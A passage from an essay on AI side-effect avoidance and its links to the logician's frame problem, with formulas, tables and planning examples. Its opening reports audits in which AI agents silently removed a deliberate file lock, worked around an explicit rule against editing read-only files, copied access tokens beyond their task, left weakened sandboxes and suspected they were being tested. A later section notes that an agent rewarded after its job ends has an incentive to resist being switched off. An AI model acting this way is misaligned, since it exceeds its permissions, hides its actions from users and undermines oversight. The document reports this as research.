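Most of this was minor, with the three models averaging between 1.38 and 1.53 on a severity scale from 1 to 10. But some individual runs are worrying. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that a file had been locked deliberately, removed the lock, and continued for about sixty more messages without telling the user.

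The high figures for read-only files might arise because agents take the error for a broken setting that they ought to repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 audits. In one of these it restated the rule in its reasoning and concluded that it needed "to work around it". In another it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, and then put its changes in a different file. For the first two models, then, the problem was mostly that the rule had not been stated, and stating it was enough to fix it. Kimi K3 also sometimes acted against an explicit instruction, as the Replit agent did.

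DeepSeek V4 Flash both played the user and judged the results, which may have affected the scores of a related model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A human check of 30 audits matched the judge's verdicts in every clear case for two of the behaviours, but in only 7 of 10 cases for edits made in response to questions. The disputed edits were to comments and documents rather than working code. The rates for colleagues' credentials may be too low, because in several audits the agent never came across any.

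### Tests by the developers

Developers can also watch how their own staff use a model before releasing it. Lim and Neo cite an example from the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's safety report on the model. A user had asked the model only to keep a job running. When it stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job. Outsiders can't check how often such incidents happen, because the companies keep the records private.

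More controlled tests suggest that newer models may be improving. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely than its predecessors to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which a model is supposed to work. In tests where Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

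That drop is large, but it may not be as large in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. Lim and Neo's audits, which didn't include any Claude models, gave less reason for this concern. No model stated outright that it was in a test, and a model seemed unsure in only 5 of the 900 audits, though the check could detect only suspicions that a model put into words.

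## What safety research took from logical AI

Several safety researchers who studied side effects compared them with the frame problem. They may have built on the earlier work in logic, or they may have met a similar difficulty on their own and noticed the resemblance afterwards. The problem's name, its statement, the techniques for solving it, and the people who worked on it carried over into safety research to very different degrees.

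### A thousand paperclips

When Amodei and colleagues presented side effects as a research problem, they noted an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" in Armstrong (2012), *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong was thinking about superintelligence rather than office robots. An AI built to make paperclips might fill the universe with them, and Armstrong wanted one that would make about a thousand and leave everything else alone. Armstrong asked readers for any existing mathematical tools that might help. The post didn't mention the frame problem, although logicians had spent four decades on how to describe what actions leave unchanged.

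In Armstrong's thought experiment, a "master" AI writes the program for a "disciple" AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master predicts what will happen if the program arrives and what will happen if it doesn't, and tries to keep the difference small. It compares the two futures on a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the price of circus tickets.

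One reader objected that an AI with such a penalty might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects. Another suggested testing the idea by running Conway's Game of Life with and without the AI and comparing the results. SafeLife later measured side effects in almost the same way, though its designers may never have seen the comment.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned the post into a set of formal proposals. One of them is this penalty:

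R = max over *w* of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

Here X is the event that somebody successfully switches on the AI, and V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world *w*. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list. The variables should be as diverse as possible, and could include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that restraining a superintelligent AI would take millions of variables, if not billions.

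McCarthy and Hayes had wanted to get rid of long lists, but Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a long list of variables, because each extra one makes it harder for the AI to gain power without disturbing something. A persistence default is useful because most actions leave most facts alone, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein started from physics, where anything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles everywhere. They therefore had to define which changes are important, a question logicians had mostly settled in advance by choosing the fluents.

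This led them to a puzzle that philosophers had already connected with the frame problem. They considered having an AI learn what "low impact" means from cases where a second AI is switched off, then apply the concept when the second AI is on. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits every case in which the other AI is off. They cited Goodman for the general difficulty, and his "grue" resembles Fodor's fridgeons. Their references include no logical work on action, so they seem to have reached the puzzle on their own. This is the best evidence that safety researchers discovered part of the problem independently.

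### Where the name appears

The name joined this line of research in 2016, in a footnote. Amodei and colleagues wrote, "Intuitively, this seems related to the frame problem", and cited McCarthy and Hayes. Two years later came Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, who made the same connection in one sentence. The main papers compare as follows:

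| Work | Mention of the frame problem | Source cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2012 | none | none |
| Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017 | none | none |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | one footnote | McCarthy and Hayes |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | one sentence | McCarthy and Hayes |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | none | none |
| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | one paragraph | McCarthy and Hayes; work on program verification |
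| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | introduction and conclusion | proceedings of a 1987 workshop |

Turner's two papers suggest that the comparison to the frame problem came after the method. The 2019 paper introduced AUP without mentioning the frame problem, and the comparison appeared a year later in the SafeLife paper. That paper cites the whole workshop volume, edited by Frank Brown, without pointing to any particular argument in it.

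The critics of planning left even less trace. None of the 170 references in Amodei and colleagues' paper is to Dreyfus, Brooks, Agre or Suchman. This is limited evidence, because people don't cite everything that has influenced them. Amodei and colleagues could have learned about the frame problem in a general AI course. They also thank Peter Norvig for feedback, and his standard textbook with Stuart Russell covers the problem. But a paper that relied on Dreyfus's or Agre's arguments would normally have cited them, so those arguments probably did not shape the 2016 research programme directly.

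### How much of the problem came with the name

Turner and colleagues explain the comparison with the frame problem by saying that "each action can have many effects" and that nobody can penalise all the bad ones. McCarthy and Hayes had nearly the opposite complaint, that each action leaves many things unaffected, but both complaints involve a list too long to write.

Shah and colleagues used more of the original statement of the frame problem, comparing reward functions with both that problem and its counterpart in software verification. A reward function usually covers what a robot should do but omits the "frame properties", their term for what it shouldn't do. The comparison with software is closer because frame conditions, like the limits on a robot, are requirements rather than predictions.

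"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" (Shah et al., 2019) also aimed to "infer frame properties automatically". Meyer had proposed something similar for software in 2015, but his method starts from a procedure's postconditions, while the paper's method starts from the state of the environment when the robot arrives, such as vases that are still intact. This is the clearest case in which safety researchers adopted the frame problem's statement as well as its name. However, the passage is part of the paper's survey of related work, and the paper attributes its method to a different observation, that people have already arranged their surroundings.

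### Techniques and people

The techniques mostly came from reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues linked the starting-state baseline to research on safe exploration, which tries to ensure that a learning agent can return to where it began. They took the inaction baseline from Armstrong and Levinstein. In 2019 Turner and colleagues adopted the division into baseline and distance measure, and showed that relative reachability is a special case of AUP. Shah and colleagues adapted a method for inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour. None of these papers used circumscription or successor state axioms.

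Logical AI offered safety research less than the shared term "frame problem" suggests. Reiter's axioms help a program predict that a vase will break. The gridworld agents used in safety research could usually get such predictions from a simulator, but they had no incentive to avoid breaking the vase.

Weld and Etzioni's work would have been more useful, since `dont-disturb` and `restore` both compare later states with the starting one. Amodei and colleagues cited it only in a survey of related efforts near the end, not in their discussion of side effects, and described it as a proposal to formalise Asimov's law that focused mainly on classical planning. Armstrong and Levinstein, Krakovna and colleagues, and both of Turner's papers don't cite it. Weld and Etzioni had already separated harm that an agent must never do from mess that it may clean up afterwards, a distinction that a single penalty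 on change tends to blur. Their work would not have been a complete solution, because somebody has to write the constraints, which the later researchers wanted to avoid.

A few people worked in both fields. Krakovna and colleagues thank Murray Shanahan, who wrote a book on solving the frame problem, for feedback on drafts, though it is unclear from the acknowledgement whether he suggested the comparison. Sheila McIlraith, a former doctoral student of Reiter's, is a stronger link. She published her solution to the ramification problem in 1997, and 25 years later she and three colleagues brought side effects into classical planning.

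### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

Klassen and colleagues asked how a planner could avoid negative side effects when nobody has told it which changes people mind. Simply minimising change is one option, but they argued that an important kind of harm is getting in somebody else's way. They defined three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change to a fluent that the goal didn't ask for.
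- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal stops working, whether or not a different way remains.

In the room with the vase, the straight route has four fluent side effects: the robot is no longer at the door, it is now at the window, the box is no longer at the door, and the vase is broken. The corner route has only the first three, so a planner that minimises fluent side effects will take the corner route.

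Their main example shows why this isn't always enough. A robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory, but it leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three cells on the way, which is enough for the beaver to reach the tree and the raccoon to reach the fountain, but the raccoon can't take the route it had planned. Its detour is a policy side effect without a goal side effect.

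To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the task into an ordinary planning problem with costs. For fluent side effects, the planner must finish by checking off every fluent outside the goal. Checking off a fluent adds a point to the plan's cost only if the fluent has changed, so the lowest-cost plan makes the fewest unrequested changes. For goal side effects, the planner copies the state the truck leaves behind, simulates each animal's attempt to reach its goal, and restores the copy before the next attempt. Each goal the planner gives up on adds a point.

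### Reiter's theorem in a new job

For policy side effects, they used *regression*, which works out what must be true before an action for some condition to hold after it. Richard Waldinger had introduced the operation in 1975, in a technical note at SRI. In STRIPS notation, for a set of fluents φ and an action *a*, it is

R(φ, a) = (φ \ add list of *a*) ∪ precondition of *a*

provided that *a* deletes nothing in φ. If it does, no earlier state would work. Here is the robot's straight route, from the goal back to the start:

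- goal: {`box-at-window`}
- before putting down: {`robot-at-window`, `holding-box`}
- before crossing the middle: {`robot-at-door`, `holding-box`}
- before picking up: {`robot-at-door`, `box-at-door`}

The starting state contains both fluents in the last line, so the plan works. Reiter's regression theorem guarantees that this test is correct. Klassen and colleagues took the STRIPS version from Christian Muise's doctoral thesis. It says that a sequence of actions is a plan if and only if the starting state satisfies the result of the regression. If the designer adds `vase-intact` to the goal, the test fails at "cross the middle", because that action deletes that fluent.

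Suppose the raccoon's plan is a series of moves towards the fountain. Regression gives the conditions under which the last move would succeed, then the last two, and so on back to the whole plan. The planner tests whether the state after the truck's journey satisfies any of these conditions. If it does, the raccoon can resume its plan from the corresponding move. If it satisfies none of them, and the raccoon isn't already at the fountain, the truck has caused a policy side effect.

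The formula passes any fluent that an action doesn't mention back to the earlier state unchanged, so it contains a persistence default applied in reverse. Safety research inherited this technique from logical AI, since a planner uses a solution to the frame problem to determine whether one agent's actions will spoil another's plans. The theorem supplies only that prediction, so Klassen and colleagues had to add a penalty to make the truck avoid spoiling those plans.

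### What the planners found

They tested the method on the wildlife problem and on eleven problems adapted from three domains in planning competitions. The table gives four of the twelve results. "Changed" is the number of fluent side effects, and "blocked" is the number of other agents' goals that became unreachable:

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with fewest changes | Plan protecting goals | Planning time, ordinary / protecting goals |
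|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 3 goals | 17 changed, 3 blocked | 13 changed, 3 blocked | 1 blocked | 0.5 / 38.0 seconds |
| Floortile A, 2 goals | 6 changed, 0 blocked | 2 changed, 1 blocked | 0 blocked | 0.5 / 56.4 seconds |
| Floortile C, 4 goals | 5 changed, 1 blocked | 1 changed, 0 blocked | 0 blocked | 0.5 / 97.2 seconds |
| Storage C, 4 goals | 14 changed, 2 blocked | 10 changed, 0 blocked | 0 blocked | 0.4 / 16.2 seconds |

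The number of changes a plan makes is an unreliable guide to harm, at least as other agents would judge it. In the wildlife problem, minimising change left the animals no better off, because the count treats all oily cells alike and so did not favour cleaning the ones on the animals' routes. In the first floortile problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. In the storage problem, though, minimising change was enough to unblock both goals.

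Protecting goals directly worked better but took much longer, though the times aren't strictly comparable because the goal-protecting problems needed a different planner. The method also scaled badly with irrelevant objects. Adding two useless copies of every object to the storage problem raised the time needed to translate it for goal protection from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds, because the program listed every possible action in advance, including actions on objects that didn't matter.

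The designer no longer has to think of every fragile object, but does have to tell the planner which goals other agents might have. If the list omits reaching the fountain, the truck may flood the path there with oil. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that, to protect the listed goals, a robot could disrupt others that were left out.

The experiments assume, as classical planning does, that nothing else changes while the agent acts. For example, the animals wait until the truck has finished. Without that assumption, minimising change can lead the agent to interfere, as in the sushi gridworld. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a robot penalised for any departure from the initial state broke a moving toy train to keep it where it was.

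### Which way the influence ran

Klassen and colleagues took their question from machine learning and their tools from logical AI. They quote the 2016 safety paper in their first paragraph and credit work in reinforcement learning by Krakovna, Turner and others as their inspiration. They use the phrase "frame assumption" once and never mention the frame problem. This suggests that the frame problem did not reach AI safety through a student of Reiter's.

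Relative reachability and AUP mostly measured the agent's own abilities. Later work also considered how the agent's actions affect what other agents can do. If a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still reach the tool, but shorter agents can't. A penalty that covers only the robot's abilities would miss this.

Klassen and colleagues don't cite Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper either. They describe their own paper as introducing the problem to researchers in symbolic planning, although planning researchers had met it before. They may not have known about the 1994 paper, or may have thought it too different because it starts with constraints that a user has already stated.

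The paper proposes that the subject seemed new because people usually design planning domains by hand for particular tasks, and often leave out the symbols needed to describe side effects. Etzioni and Weld's softbot fits this explanation well. It used general descriptions of UNIX commands, which had to cover files unrelated to the current request, so the danger to those files was visible in the model. The explanation also suggests that more planning researchers will meet the problem as they begin to use broad models learned from data.

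The group has also applied its idea of considering other agents to reinforcement learning. The 2022 paper lists two follow-ups by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and McIlraith, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* and *Be Considerate*, which train agents to consider what others will be able to do. The group's University of Toronto web page, *AI Safety and Side Effects*, describes the common subject as AI systems that follow underspecified objectives, and doesn't mention the frame problem.

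## Missing constraints compared with the old logical problems

Turner writes in his thesis that avoiding side effects poses "a version of the 'frame problem'". Most safety researchers who make this comparison give it no more than a paragraph and don't discuss the ramification and qualification problems, so the comparison with those two has to be worked out from the problems themselves. If the likeness is close, an agent that solved all three problems should need little more to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase.

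### A belief and a preference

The frame problem and the side-effect problem both begin with a list too long to write, and researchers in both fields replaced the list with a default. Leike and colleagues called listing every safety constraint "labor-intensive and brittle" and wanted agents to have a general heuristic against side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide a reward function into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment, whatever the task. They liken the second part to the frame problem because the designer must also predict "what is supposed to remain unchanged". They consider a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation of that part.

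The word "supposed" has two meanings here. A logician assumes that the vase will stay intact, while its owner requires it to.

A default belief can be checked against the world. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, treats persistence rules as approximations, each true with probability at least 1 − ε. If a conclusion follows from several such rules, the chance that it is false is at most the sum of the chances that each rule is false. If a plan can fail only when one of 20 facts changes, and each has a 0.1% chance of changing, the plan will work at least 98% of the time. A program can estimate these chances by recording how often such facts change.

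Amodei and colleagues argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most accidental changes are for the worse. The default preference depends on this factual claim. Records of broken vases aren't enough to test it, because they don't show whether anybody minds. Testing it also requires evidence about people, such as their complaints or the trouble they have taken to walk round the vase.

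The same rule can also go wrong in different ways, depending on whether it is a belief or a preference. A robot that believes a toy train stays where it is will wrongly predict the position of a train that is running round a track. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a preference for the train to stay where it was led the robot to break the train.

Perfect prediction doesn't remove the difference. The planning agents in Turner's comparison of AUP variants had perfect models of their gridworlds, but those with a badly chosen baseline still failed some of the tests. Lindner and colleagues' definition likewise counts only side effects that would still occur if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward function.

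### Foreseeing indirect effects

Turner's version of the complaint is that an action can have too many effects for anyone to penalise all the bad ones. This is closer to the ramification problem than to the frame problem. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call the ramification problem the dual of the frame problem, because solving it spares the designer from listing everything an action changes, whereas solving the frame problem spares the designer from listing everything the action leaves alone.

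Here the old problem is part of the new one, because an agent can't deliberately avoid an indirect effect that it doesn't foresee. When the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, a rule to spare the backups would have helped only if the agent had found out that the backups were on that volume. *ProRAC* (2025), which uses language models to work out the state of the world after each action, reports errors of this kind. When an action affected several objects, the models sometimes updated only some of them.

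Better predictions don't determine which effects matter to people. They can even make an agent less useful if it is penalized for all change. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent with a powerful physics engine in a chaotic environment. It foresees that almost any action will change a great deal, so the penalty pushes it towards doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues conclude that such an agent needs an equally intelligent penalty rather than worse predictions, since it needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

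### Failing, and succeeding unacceptably

By the early 1980s, according to Vo and Foo, researchers saw the frame and qualification problems as two examples of common-sense reasoning, and many hoped to solve them with nonmonotonic logic. Missing constraints fit the same pattern. McCarthy's default for the boat was that it gets across unless something is abnormal. The corresponding default for a plan is that it is acceptable unless something is abnormal:

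reaches-goal(plan) ∧ ¬ab(plan) → acceptable(plan)

Breaking a vase or wiping a database makes a plan abnormal, but nobody can list every abnormality beforehand. A program that assumes everything is normal unless it has an axiom to the contrary will therefore accept any harmful method that nobody thought to forbid.

The likeness breaks down when the agent acts. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 1 for delivering the box, and the designer has left something out:

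| What the designer left out | What happens | Reward expected | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precondition: the box must not be bolted to the floor | The box stays by the door | 1 | 0 |
| A constraint: the vase must not break | The box reaches the window and the vase breaks | 1 | 1 |

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the gap between predicted and received reward. The bolted box produces a gap of 1, which the robot can use to revise its estimates, but the broken vase produces no gap. If the robot's model had wrongly predicted that the vase would survive, the robot could detect the pieces and learn that this route breaks vases, but it would not learn to avoid the route.

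The contrast isn't absolute. A missed precondition can also go unnoticed, as when a backup program reports success but has written an empty file. And if people find out about a broken vase in time, their complaints can give the agent the missing signal, provided it can learn from them.

Juba argues that plans based on approximate rules are useful under ordinary circumstances, even though they sometimes fail for reasons nobody anticipated. This is reasonable if someone notices the failures and can try again. It is less reassuring when constraints are missing, because a plan that reached its goal but did damage on the way would not be counted as a failure.

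A designer can turn some constraints into preconditions. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete live data, a delete command fails and returns an error. But the error may not show whether the agent has hit a deliberate limit or a fault, as with the read-only files in Lim and Neo's audits.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied what an agent should do while it has no signal at all. In their model, a person knows the true reward function and reveals it at some random time, and until then the agent can't learn anything about it. A side effect is negative if it reduces how much of the true reward the agent could still obtain. If the person has the same chance *p* of revealing the reward at each step, the agent's best policy before then is to maximise

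R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

Here R̄(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, averaged over all the reward functions the agent considers possible. V̄(s) is the greatest discounted reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if it knew the true function, averaged in the same way. The second term gives the agent its reason to keep options open. If nobody will ever reveal the true reward, *p* is 0 and that term disappears.

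They tested AUP against an agent with no penalty in two small gridworlds, revealing the true objective at step 10. With 1,000 random objectives, AUP scored higher on 78% of them in the gridworld with the box, but on only 49% in the one where the agent can bump into a person, and they were unsure why. When the true objective penalised the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 points in the first gridworld and 495 in the second. When it rewarded the side effect instead, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points. An agent that has kept its options open loses little if people turn out to want the change, whereas an agent that has already wedged the box in the corner can't respond to a correction. This is a good reason for caution, but it assumes that people will later correct the agent.

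### Counting changes and finding causes

Researchers in both fields tried to minimise change, but simply counting changes was misleading. In logical AI, the count didn't determine whether Fred died in the Yale shooting problem, and in AI safety it didn't distinguish sliding a box, which can be undone, from wedging it in a corner, which can't.

Both fields then turned to what causes each change. Lin's theory requires a cause before a fluent can change, so the gun can't become unloaded while somebody just waits. *Metatheory of actions* uses a related method, in which the designer states which actions can influence which fluents. The program can then deduce that shooting somebody with a loaded gun stops them walking, though the designer must still state that shooting can influence walking. The inaction baselines in safety research similarly attribute to the agent only the changes that would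 not have happened if it had done nothing.

A logician usually needs to find only the cause of a change, because the aim is to work out what happened. A safety researcher also needs to know whether the change was harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's movements could slightly alter the weather or, through the same chaotic processes, set off a hurricane. The agent would cause both, but people would mind only the hurricane.

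Knowing what caused a change also doesn't determine whether an agent should undo it. An agent should close the door it opened on its way to the shop, but it shouldn't put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by noting that opening the door was a means to an end, while the vase's survival was the result somebody wanted. They reject Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its job is done has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

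Inaction also plays a different role in the two problems. In the shooting example, the intended conclusion is that waiting changes nothing that matters. In side-effect avoidance, using inaction as the baseline assumes that waiting is safe, but an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. A penalty for departing from that baseline would discourage the agent from steering.

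### Values and the relevance problem

Some published arguments connect values with the philosophers' relevance problem rather than the 1969 problem. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes an "extended frame problem", in which any fixed statement of values will fit badly with the new situations an AI system itself creates. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean clarity or accuracy, and the original training didn't distinguish them. Spizzirri holds that retraining on new preferences won't help, because people will express those preferences in the old concepts.

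This difficulty is real, but it doesn't explain the broken vase, because the designer already had the right concept and simply left it out. Spizzirri's claim about retraining also seems too strong, because people revise their concepts as circumstances change. Anyone who understands the difference between a clear explanation and an accurate one can use it when rating a system's answers. Spizzirri's main objection is narrower than the claim about retraining suggests, since it applies only to specifications that people have stopped updating.

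*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (Horgan and Timmons, 2009) addresses an older dispute in ethics. Moral generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). The particularists' main motivation is that principles often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions (*Moral Particularism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, it is wrong to delete somebody's only copy of a file unless the owner asks for it, but it is still wrong if somebody has tricked the owner into asking.

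Horgan and Timmons begin with the view that thinking consists of applying rules, like those of a computer program, to mental representations. The relevance problem has remained unsolved on this view. They argue that the lessons this holds about human thought favour the claims that no set of exceptionless principles fully captures morality and that people don't need such principles to master it. If the first claim is true, nobody could ever finish a list of constraints for an agent. The second is more encouraging because it implies that people manage without such a list.

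The step from how people think to what morality is like is open to question. A generalist could reply that a principle may be true even if nobody uses it to make decisions, just as the laws of mechanics apply to a cyclist who couldn't state them. Language models also complicate the starting point, because they are computer programs that often pick out what is relevant. But they slightly support the second claim, since one of the four agents in Qu and colleagues' untidy-folder test spared the credentials without being told to.
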